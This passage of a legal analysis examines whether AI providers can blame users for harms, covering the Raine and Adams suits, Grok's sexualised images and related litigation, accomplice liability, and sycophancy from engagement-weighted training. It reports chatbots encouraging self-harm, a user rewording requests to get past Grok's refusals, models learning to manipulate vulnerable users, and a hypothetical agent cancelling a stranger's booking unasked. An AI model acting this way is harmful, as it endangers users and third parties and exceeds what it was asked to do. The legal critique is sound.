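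Suzanne Adams did nothing wrong, so her estate has no fault of its own to subtract. Her son's fault could still cost it money. California makes each defendant pay only its own share of non-economic losses, such as the loss of a relative's companionship, while a defendant may have to pay all the economic losses. Suppose a jury awards $1 million for economic losses and $9 million for the rest, and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the son and 40 percent to OpenAI. OpenAI would owe

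$$1+0.4\times 9=4.6$$

million dollars. The estate could try to collect the other $5.4 million from the son's estate, which may not have it. Blaming the user can therefore save a provider more than half the damages even when the user's victim is blameless and the provider loses the case.

### Terms that make users responsible for outputs

A provider can also try to settle the question by contract before anything goes wrong. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT that applied in the European Union in November 2025. Two people independently coded each service's terms using 59 questions, then resolved their disagreements. All six services made users responsible and liable for both inputs and outputs. None accepted liability for outputs or explained how users could control them.

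Pandit and colleagues consider this defence unworkable because users can't inspect the model or the system prompt and can only reword their prompts and try again. Their objection is strong when a user gets something he did not ask for, but weaker when he knowingly requests an illegal image and the system produces it.

Software developers agree to similar terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) studied 14 policy documents covering nine coding tools. The providers generally gave users whatever rights they had in the output and made the users responsible for checking it. Two of them, Cursor and Replit, required users to cover certain losses arising from their use of the tools. Anthropic capped its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid, whichever was greater.

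OpenAI offered some business customers protection against claims over outputs, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. A provider can evidently accept part of the risk when a customer has enough bargaining power. Treude also questions whether terms written for a person who reviews each suggestion suit agents that make many changes on their own.

Ownership clauses don't prove that users created the output. A person who buys a cake owns it without having baked it.

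American courts enforce many online contracts, even if the customer clicked "agree" without reading, but they are much less willing to enforce terms that excuse a company from liability for injuring people. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), where a new car's brakes had failed, California's Supreme Court held that the dealer's contract could not limit its strict liability for the injuries. The Restatement (Third) takes the same position on new products that injure people. California law also invalidates terms that excuse fraud or wilful injury, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot even cap the damages for wilful injury.

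Providers therefore gain an advantage if a court calls a chatbot a service. An adult can sometimes waive a claim for ordinary negligence, especially for a recreational activity such as skydiving. But in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's waiver because patients needed the service and had no power to negotiate. A chatbot falls somewhere between a hospital and a skydiving company. It is closer to a hospital when its provider promotes it for health advice.

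California law also generally lets a minor cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies in that period, the heirs or the personal representative can cancel it. The Raines could therefore try to cancel the terms that OpenAI cites against their son. Courts have sometimes prevented minors from rejecting an inconvenient clause while continuing to use the service, but Adam can't be accused of keeping any benefit. Cancelling the contract would not change what he knew, so OpenAI could still use the warnings he saw as evidence of comparative fault.

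Suzanne Adams never agreed to her son's contract with OpenAI, so his acceptance of its terms does not defeat her estate's claim. Relatives of a user who died have a weaker position. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old scuba student had signed a release and then drowned. A California appeals court held that the release did not waive his parents' own rights but still defeated their wrongful death claim, because he had agreed to bear the risk. To use the same defence, a provider would first have to show that its terms described the danger clearly enough for an adult user to have agreed to bear it.

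European consumers have broader protection. Pandit and colleagues argue that the one-sided terms are potentially unfair under EU law, which considers good faith and whether a term creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive lists terms that limit a seller's liability for a consumer's death or injury among those that may be unfair. The revised Product Liability Directive prohibits companies from using contracts to exclude their liability under the directive.

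### What California's AB 316 leaves open

California passed a law in 2025 against the opposite defence, which blames the AI instead of the user. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. If a landlord's chatbot tells a tenant that a faulty boiler is safe, neither the landlord nor the developer can avoid responsibility merely by saying that the chatbot acted autonomously.

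AB 316 expressly allows defendants to raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether somebody else was at fault. OpenAI could therefore still make all its main arguments about Adam Raine, because none requires it to say that ChatGPT acted on its own. By ruling out that defence, the law may encourage providers to rely more heavily on the user's conduct.

The boundary will be difficult to apply when a provider says that nobody could have predicted a reply. If the provider means that it is not responsible because the model acted independently, AB 316 rules the argument out. If it means that careful testing would not have revealed the danger, the argument concerns foreseeability and remains available, but the provider would have to explain what testing it did. A judge may have to look beyond the provider's wording to tell which argument it is making.

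## When the user directs the system against someone else

Someone who uses a chatbot or image generator to hurt another person is plainly responsible for doing so, but one person can be fully responsible without making anyone else less so. If a woman pays a man to burn down a shop, both are guilty of the whole arson. This counts against the excuse's fourth premise, that the user's choice takes the responsibility away from the provider, even though the premise looks most convincing when the user sets out to hurt someone.

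A provider therefore has to show both that the user was guilty and that the provider itself did nothing wrong. A court might find that it knowingly helped the wrongdoer, or carelessly failed to guard against a crime it should have expected.

### What counts as helping

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is the leading American decision on helping a wrongdoer. A gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on 1 January 2017. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that covers anyone who aids an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group was using their services, and that their recommender algorithms had helped it find an audience.

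The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It described aiding as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had given the Islamic State the same service as everybody else, and the relatives did not allege that anyone had used it to plan the attack. The Court also said that a plaintiff with weak evidence of knowledge needs stronger evidence of help, and vice versa.

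A helper can be liable without knowing the exact crime. The Court took its framework from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar killed a doctor who surprised him. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, had kept his records and typed letters for his sales of stolen goods. She wasn't at the scene and denied knowing about the burglaries. A federal appeals court still held her liable for the killing, because she must have known she was helping with something criminal, and violence is a foreseeable result of burglary.

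In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by Mexico against American gun makers. Mexico alleged that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court held that a company doesn't aid crimes merely by knowing that some of its goods will reach criminals. The ruling helps AI providers a great deal, since every large provider knows that some of its users intend harm.

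A chatbot's help is more specific than Twitter's, however. Twitter's software handled the Islamic State's posts like any others, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer to what one person has asked. If that person has described a plan to hurt someone, the answer may help with that plan. A victim would have more trouble proving that the company knew this, because usually nobody there has read the conversation. A filter may have flagged it, but courts normally consider what people knew. The victim would probably have to show that employees saw the warning or deliberately avoided looking.

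### Failing to guard against a crime

A negligence claim doesn't require the provider to have known about a particular criminal. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing after him on the freeway forced another car off the road, killing its driver. Although the station had not told anyone to speed, California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it because its contest had created the danger and reckless driving was a predictable result. For the same reason, a crime that a careless company should have expected is rarely a superseding cause.

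The law is more lenient towards someone who only fails to stop a crime. A passer-by who overhears a threat generally has no legal duty to report it. Certain relationships create exceptions, the best known of which comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman, and later did. The court held that a therapist who should recognise such a danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

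Someone harmed by a chatbot user will usually compare the provider to the radio station, while the provider will compare itself to the passer-by. The first comparison fits better when the system made something that the wrongdoer used, and the second when the system only received a confession.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images posted on the platform. Users could tag Grok's public account with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in reply. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

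In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The surge began when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that studies online abuse, produced the most widely quoted estimate of how many of these images were sexual. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, or 65 percent, which scales up to about three million. It found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children:

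$$\frac{101}{20{,}000}\times 4.62\ \text{million}\approx 23{,}300$$

The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so chance could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the group classified every image correctly. The figure of three million depends much more on the definition than on chance. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear and did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users were presumably editing pictures of themselves.

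Two other counts support the general picture. Conger and colleagues had AI models examine 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53 percent of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. Even the lowest of these estimates amounts to abuse on a very large scale. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest websites for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak.

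The sudden fourteenfold increase in altered images is hard to explain by X's users alone. They had a new feature and a famous man's demonstration of it, and the number of images fell sharply once X restricted the feature to paying customers on 8 January. Each person who asked for an abusive picture still chose to do so, but the company's decisions greatly affected how many people did.

### Blame for users, questions for the company

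In its first full response, on 3 January, X said that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploads it, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users* reports that Musk had given the same warning in his reply to the post that compared Grok to a pen.

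This is reasonable as a warning to users. A person who orders an illegal picture may deserve the same punishment as one who uploads it. But the company's part differs in the two cases. When a user uploads a picture, X only displays it. Here Grok made the picture and posted it from its own account.

By 14 January Musk was blaming "adversarial hacking of Grok", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. This is a different defence, because hacking means that someone broke the system's protections. If users could get these images simply by asking, the system was working as built. Evidence about the main wave of images fits simple requests better than hacking. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that a picture and a few words were enough.

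X announced on 14 January that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes. The restriction did not at first cover Grok's separate app or website. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users told it that the people shown had not consented.

Regulators mostly asked about the company's precautions. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features. Authorities in Britain, Ireland, Canada and Japan also began or widened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Thirty-five US attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

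New laws put the duty directly on the provider by making it an offence to offer certain tools, so the user's guilt is no defence. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Minnesota banned apps and websites that let users make such images from 1 August, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the Minnesota law while xAI challenges it, although the US Justice Department had sided with the company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

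### An order without a finding of liability

A Dutch judge acted without deciding how to divide the blame. Offlimits, a foundation that fights online sexual abuse, asked the Amsterdam court for an urgent order against xAI and X. At the hearing in March, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users do, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026).

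The defendants also argued that the user makes the image and only "uses Grok as a tool". In its *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026*, the Amsterdam District Court replied that this did not prevent an order, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is the right party to prevent unlawful images. The judge granted the order without deciding whether xAI was independently liable alongside its users. The judgment is therefore narrower than Jahangir (2026) suggests in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, which describes the court as rejecting xAI's argument that liability lay with users.

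An order to stop is meant to prevent future harm, so it depends more on who can block new images than on who is to blame for earlier ones. If a landlord's tenants keep throwing bottles from a roof, a judge can order the landlord to lock the roof door without deciding whether he must compensate the people already hurt.

The company's claims about its safeguards also damaged its case. On 9 March its lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could still make intimate images of real people without consent. That same day, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real man, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. The judge also noted that the defendants called such output impossible while arguing that no one could guarantee full compliance.

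They had also not tested requests that specified a child's age, because such requests are prohibited. This is an obstacle to safety testing, since making abuse images can be a crime even for a tester. But a company that has not run the test can't be certain of the result. The court set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, for each company that disobeys.

### The victims' suits

The people in the pictures have brought several kinds of claim against xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI. None appears to have reached a verdict.

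Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January over sexualised images that Grok had allegedly made of her. xAI almost immediately sued her in return, because X's terms require users to bring disputes in Texas, Fortune (2026) reported. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* (2026). Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that in August the company was still asking the Texas court to let its case continue.

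The dispute shows that a contract written for users can also affect victims. It concerns terms that St. Clair accepted as a user of X, although her complaint is about pictures that other people requested. A clause in those terms can determine where she sues, but accepting it doesn't make her the author of the requests.

The same clause came up in a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position. A South Carolina woman filed it in California on 23 January after Grok allegedly altered a photograph of her fully dressed to show her in a bikini and posted the result. She accuses xAI of negligence and defective design, among other things, and says it did not use standard methods to remove sexual and abusive material from Grok's training data. If she can prove that, she will have identified a failure by the company that came before any user's request.

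Three more people joined the suit. xAI argued that the three plaintiffs who use X clicked "Got it" on a notice about the new terms, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The fourth is not alleged to use X. She learned of the pictures after police arrested her father, who had allegedly used Grok to make sexual pictures of her as a minor. In late September, Judge Casey Pitts, who had earlier ruled on Forrest's suit against Meta, refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

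Three Tennessee teenagers sued in California on 16 March, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) presents the case as a possible test of Section 230. Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, xAI would have trouble with that defence, because the original photographs were lawful and Grok added what made the new images illegal.

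Another plaintiff, from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather made more than 7,000 abusive images from one photograph of her at age 11. According to the complaint, which Techdirt quotes, he chose Grok because it was "less restrictive than other AI models". If that is true, he looked for the system with the weakest safeguards, and stronger ones might have left him without an equally easy way to make the images. Providers often argue that a determined wrongdoer would have got the same result elsewhere, and he might have found an uncensored model to run on his own computer.

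Another proposed class action, filed in August, alleges that xAI used abusive outputs to train later versions of Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the allegation is true, the company trained the system it offered to later users partly on the product of earlier users' crimes.

Baltimore sued on 25 March under consumer protection law. Such a case can be decided on what the company told the public about its product, so the city may not have to establish who made any particular image.

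### Asato's claim in London

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, is suing in London's High Court for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Users had generated sexualised images of her with Grok, including a video showing the lead-up to a sexual assault. She says the way Grok's developer designed and trained it made this possible.

The company makes this excuse in its written defence of 29 October, which says that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). It also argues that the images it left online could not breach her privacy because reasonable viewers would recognise them as fictitious. The company had removed other material, including the video, for breaking its terms.

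Asato replied that the company wanted "to have it both ways". She says it admits that its system rewrote users' requests to add its own graphic details, drew on images from across the internet and published the results from an account the company controls. If she has described the admission fairly, the statement about prompts is true but irrelevant. Even if the company did not decide what users typed, its software wrote part of the text that the image model received.

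The rewriting also makes the first premise easier to test than in most cases. A court could compare the user's request, the rewritten version and the picture. If a graphic detail first appears in the rewritten version, the system added it. The company has a much better argument about details the user asked for.

### xAI's suit against Harwood

xAI's suit against Terry Harwood, filed in a Texas federal court in July, reverses the roles. Its complaint calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as Tech Brew reports. It also says that Grok refused Harwood's requests because they violated its rules, and that he kept altering them until he got around its safeguards. Harwood had not publicly responded to the suit when The Next Web covered it, so these remain one side's claims.

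The two descriptions of Grok don't fit together well, because a system that recognises and rejects abusive requests treats lawful and unlawful input differently. Unlike a pen, which can't refuse to write a threat, such a system isn't neutral in the sense the third premise requires. xAI would do better to stop calling Grok neutral and argue that it built something safer than a neutral tool, and that Harwood then defeated the safeguards.

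According to the complaint, the company had also suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Those reports led to at least 244 arrests, according to the same filing.

These numbers are evidence of diligence because they show a working system that detects abuse, and some of the arrests may have protected children. But federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, so the reports partly show that the company obeyed the law. The quality of the reports also matters. The Wyoming plaintiff alleges that xAI's report about her stepfather contained only the original photograph, and that the company did not respond when investigators asked for the images Grok had made from it.

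The same numbers are evidence that xAI knew about this use of Grok, which it could hardly call unforeseeable after tens of thousands of reports. Under *Taamneh*, knowing about misuse in general would not make the company an accomplice to each user. But in a negligence or design case, that knowledge could be enough to show that the company needed to take precautions, and the parties would then argue about whether its precautions were good enough.

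Refusals don't answer that question by themselves. Suppose a filter stops 98 of every 100 abusive requests, and each request has the same chance of getting through. A user who makes 50 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$$

If the provider suspends the account after five refusals, the chance falls to

$$1-0.98^{5}\approx 0.10$$

The filter is equally accurate in both cases, and the second provider would record fewer refusals. Real attempts are not independent, because a persistent user learns from each refusal and a suspended user may return. Still, the example shows why a long list of refusals to one person can count against a provider. A shop assistant behaves well by refusing to sell a knife to a man who is threatening his wife, but if the shop sells it to him on his tenth visit, the nine refusals prove that the staff had reason to know they shouldn't.

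To tell diligence from mere knowledge, a jury would want to know how many abusive images got through, what the company did about an account after the first refusals, and whether it fixed weaknesses when it found them. Harwood's case could reveal some of those facts, because he could try to defend himself by showing how the safeguards performed.

### When a provider could be an accomplice in Germany

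Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, asked who commits a crime under German law when someone uses a model to make child sexual abuse material. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed a basic scenario, changing one feature at a time, such as the model's purpose, its terms of use or its moderation. They then discussed their differences until they agreed.

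They concluded that the user is the main offender and that the person legally responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding. German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, so that person might be an executive, a researcher or an independent developer. Aiding requires intent, so carelessness is not enough. But intent can include foreseeing that the user may commit the crime and accepting that risk, which is considerably easier to prove than a wish to help.

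A provider is unlikely to be charged with aiding the user if it uses state-of-the-art moderation that reduces the risk to a tolerable level. Poor or missing moderation may show that the provider accepted the risk. The safeguards on a downloadable model have to be up to date when the user downloads it. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, they have to be up to date at every request, because the provider can still improve the model.

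Banning abuse in the terms of use does not protect the provider, and prosecutors could even use the ban as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues go a little far when they say it can also show that the provider accepted the risk. A company that bans abuse and enforces the ban well has foreseen the risk without accepting it. The inference is much stronger against a company that wrote the rule and did little else.

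Features for sharing images can add to a provider's legal exposure. A provider that knows its service is spreading abuse material and allows this to continue may be aiding its distribution, or in some circumstances committing the distribution offence itself. Grok both generated images and published them in its public replies, so this part of the analysis seems especially relevant to it, although the study does not examine Grok.

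No court has tested these conclusions, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against a provider. As a warning, they cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had reached child abuse material through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year. CompuServe had only connected people to material that others had made, so its manager had a better defence than the provider of a model that makes the images.

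### The Florida State University suit

A chatbot can also give advice that helps someone commit a crime. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the Florida State shooting, sued both OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in May 2026.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT, besides giving factual answers about guns and busy times, encouraged Ikner's delusions, endorsed his view of himself as sane and helped convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change. David L. Brown (2026), in *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, quotes the allegations at length. He also reports OpenAI's statement to Reuters that ChatGPT had given factual responses available "across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful.

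That answer is fairly strong on the facts. If Ikner could have found the student union's busiest hour in seconds, ChatGPT's help may not have been substantial. But public information can still be real help when someone selects it for a known purpose. A neighbour who tells a burglar which house is empty has helped him, even if anyone could see the dark windows. So the argument depends on what Ikner had revealed to ChatGPT when he asked.

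This defense doesn't answer the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the user. Unlike a library book on firearms, a chatbot can assure a user that he is thinking clearly. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged him. The transcripts should show whether its words were encouraging, though perhaps not what effect they had on him.

In late September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360, it argued that it could not have known about Ikner's plans and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him. *Tarasoff* is of limited use to Joshi on the duty to warn, because OpenAI was not treating Ikner and nobody has suggested that he named her husband as a target. She has a better chance arguing that ChatGPT made the danger worse. Judge Conway accepted a similar theory under Florida law in Garcia's suit, though the judge in this case need not agree.

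"Could not have known" is also ambiguous. It can mean that no employee read the conversations, or that nothing in them would have worried a careful reader. OpenAI's lack of knowledge is much easier to excuse in the second case. In the first, Joshi can ask why a company that could scan the conversations had not arranged for someone to see the alarming ones.

Joshi replied in October that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

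If the case reaches a jury, Florida law may limit how much OpenAI gains by blaming Ikner. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a man shot in a Walmart car park sued over poor security. The Florida Supreme Court refused to let the defendants reduce their share of liability by blaming the gunman, because the security should have prevented his attack. Florida changed that rule for property owners in 2023, but Joshi's claims against OpenAI aren't about property it owns.

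### Agents that carry out orders

AI agents can log in to websites, send messages and buy things for a user, as well as write text and make pictures. When an agent does something unlawful on a user's instructions, the act itself passes through the provider's system.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without permission. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not the tool, does the "accessing" under this law. A user who sends an agent into somebody else's account therefore can't blame the software. Where the user gave a clear order, the ruling supports the excuse that the system only reflected the user.

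But the ruling interprets only one word in one statute, and a provider that isn't liable under the hacking law could still be sued for designing the agent carelessly. The burglar's arm is also a poor comparison when the agent chooses its own methods. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel room in a full town, and without being told to, the agent cancels a stranger's booking to free one. If only the user can be responsible, the stranger has no one to blame but a person who neither intended the harm nor had much reason to expect it.

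The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, addresses that gap. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It seems likely to protect people like the stranger with the cancelled booking. It might do less for the people in Harwood's alleged pictures, because when a user intends the harm, the developer could argue that the action was not unintended, and the draft's sponsors would have to specify whose intention counts.

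## Loosening safeguards to keep people using the product

A provider that fails to stop a harmful output can often say that it did its best, but not if it weakened a safeguard it could have kept because the safeguard made people use the product less. Proof of such a decision would probably damage the excuse that the system "only reflected the user" more than any other fact, because the provider would have helped decide, for its own gain, what a user's words would lead to. This is hard to prove because companies also loosen safeguards that work badly, and a change that helps users may well increase the share who come back.

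### How ratings and retention shape a model

The reward that a provider uses to refine a chatbot usually combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, among others. With only two signals, the reward for a reply would be

$$R=(1-\lambda)\,q+\lambda\,a$$

where *q* is the reply's score for quality and safety, *a* is its score for users' approval, and *λ* is the weight the provider gives to approval. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering reply earns the higher reward when

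$$0.6+0.3\lambda>0.9-0.5\lambda,\quad\text{that is, when }\lambda>0.375$$

If an engineer raises the weight on approval from 0 to 0.2, the frank reply still scores highest. A colleague's separate increase of the same size also looks harmless when tested alone. Together, the two changes raise the weight to 0.4, and the model learns to flatter.

Retention usually matters later, when the company decides what to release. In an A/B test, the company gives some users a new version, keeps the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups' ratings and usage. A provider can also optimise for engagement directly, as the companion-chatbot company Chai Research did. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would keep people talking. The chatbot then drafted several replies and sent the highest-scoring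 one. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer and retention rose by more than 30 percent.

Such tests can easily miss harm to a few people. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test on 10,000 people would include about seven of them, and their bad experiences would barely affect the average. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found a more worrying effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on approval from simulated users, as few as 2 percent of whom were open to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else.

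### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has admitted most of what went wrong with the update to GPT-4o that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. By its own account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When somebody pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

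OpenAI says it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It went with the users' preference over the testers' concerns, which it now describes as "the wrong call".

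OpenAI added that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", which is hard to reconcile with the excuse. Users' ratings had pushed the model towards flattery, so OpenAI could have said that the model reflected what its users wanted. Instead, it accepted that it had decided what to do with the ratings.

The claim that retention influenced the decision comes from reporting by The New York Times, not from OpenAI's account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that people who tried the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures.

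Neither account suggests that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic chatbot. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. This makes a deliberate plan less likely, but it shows that OpenAI already regarded sycophancy as a fault. OpenAI is best described as having released HH despite a warning. It deserves some credit for starting to withdraw HH after three days, even though its test users had preferred it.

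The rollback did not remove the problem, because OpenAI went back to a late-March version that Sam Altman had also considered overly sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Those gains were useful to users, so this wasn't simply a choice of profit over safety. But from then until GPT-5 replaced it in August, OpenAI knowingly kept a default model that its chief executive considered too flattering.

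HH can't have contributed to Adam Raine's death, because he died two weeks before its release. His parents' claim concerns earlier versions and the rules OpenAI wrote for them.

### The rules on conversations about suicide

The Raines allege that OpenAI twice relaxed its rules on suicide to increase engagement. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, the company replaced a rule to refuse conversations about suicide five days before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and weakened its protections again in February 2025. OpenAI's published documents partly support this claim and partly contradict it.

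| | Guidelines of July 2022 | Model Spec, May 2024 | Model Spec, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a user about self-harm | Refuse, according to the Raines | Listen, offer crisis resources, don't change or quit the conversation | Much the same, with "never" change or quit |
| Encouraging or enabling self-harm | Covered by the refusal, if the Raines are right | Forbidden | Forbidden |

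The earliest rule is the hardest to check. A news alert about the amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), quotes it as "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that.'" Fortune (2023) independently described guidelines from that date directing ChatGPT to decline inappropriate requests, but its examples involved hate and violence, not suicide.

If the quotation is accurate, the change of May 2024 did loosen the safeguards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) told the assistant to give distressed users "a space" to "feel heard and understood". But OpenAI wrote in the same document that it had not yet used the Spec in that form, although parts came from earlier training instructions, so the publication date doesn't show when ChatGPT's behaviour changed.

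The claim about February 2025 is weaker. The Raines are right that suicide no longer appeared among the prohibited types of content. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) put it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. But the news alert overstates the change in claiming that OpenAI downgraded the ban on encouragement to a duty to take care and prevent imminent harm. Under the new section, the assistant still "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and this rule had the highest level of authority, above any instruction from a user. In the section's example, the assistant refuses to describe painless methods of suicide. The advice on supporting users in distress had a lower level of authority, and users could override it.

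If the family's quotations from the chats are accurate, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's published rules when it offered to draft Adam's suicide note. In that case, OpenAI may have written an adequate rule and failed to train the model to follow it. That would help the company answer an accusation of bad motives, but not a claim that the product was defective.

The family also relies on timing. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI* alert, the share of Adam's chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 percent in January 2025 to 17 percent in April, while his total use rose sharply. A looser rule could have caused this, but so could worsening depression. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times. A system that only reflected the user would not bring up the subject six times as often as he did, but a referral to a suicide hotline also counts as a mention.

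No published document shows that OpenAI made either change to retain users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gives intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions" as one aim of the February rewrite. The family infers a commercial motive from the company's rivalry with Google. A leaked strategy paper from January 2025 gives that inference some support. According to The Decoder, it described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. But wanting people's time motivates many decisions, and the family still has to show that it motivated these changes.

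### Reports about xAI and Meta

The evidence about xAI's motives comes mainly from former employees. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Musk had pushed the company to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent with Grok, and that xAI had relaxed its controls on sexual material to make the chatbot more popular. If a court found this to be true, xAI would have trouble blaming users alone for the many images of undressed people that followed.

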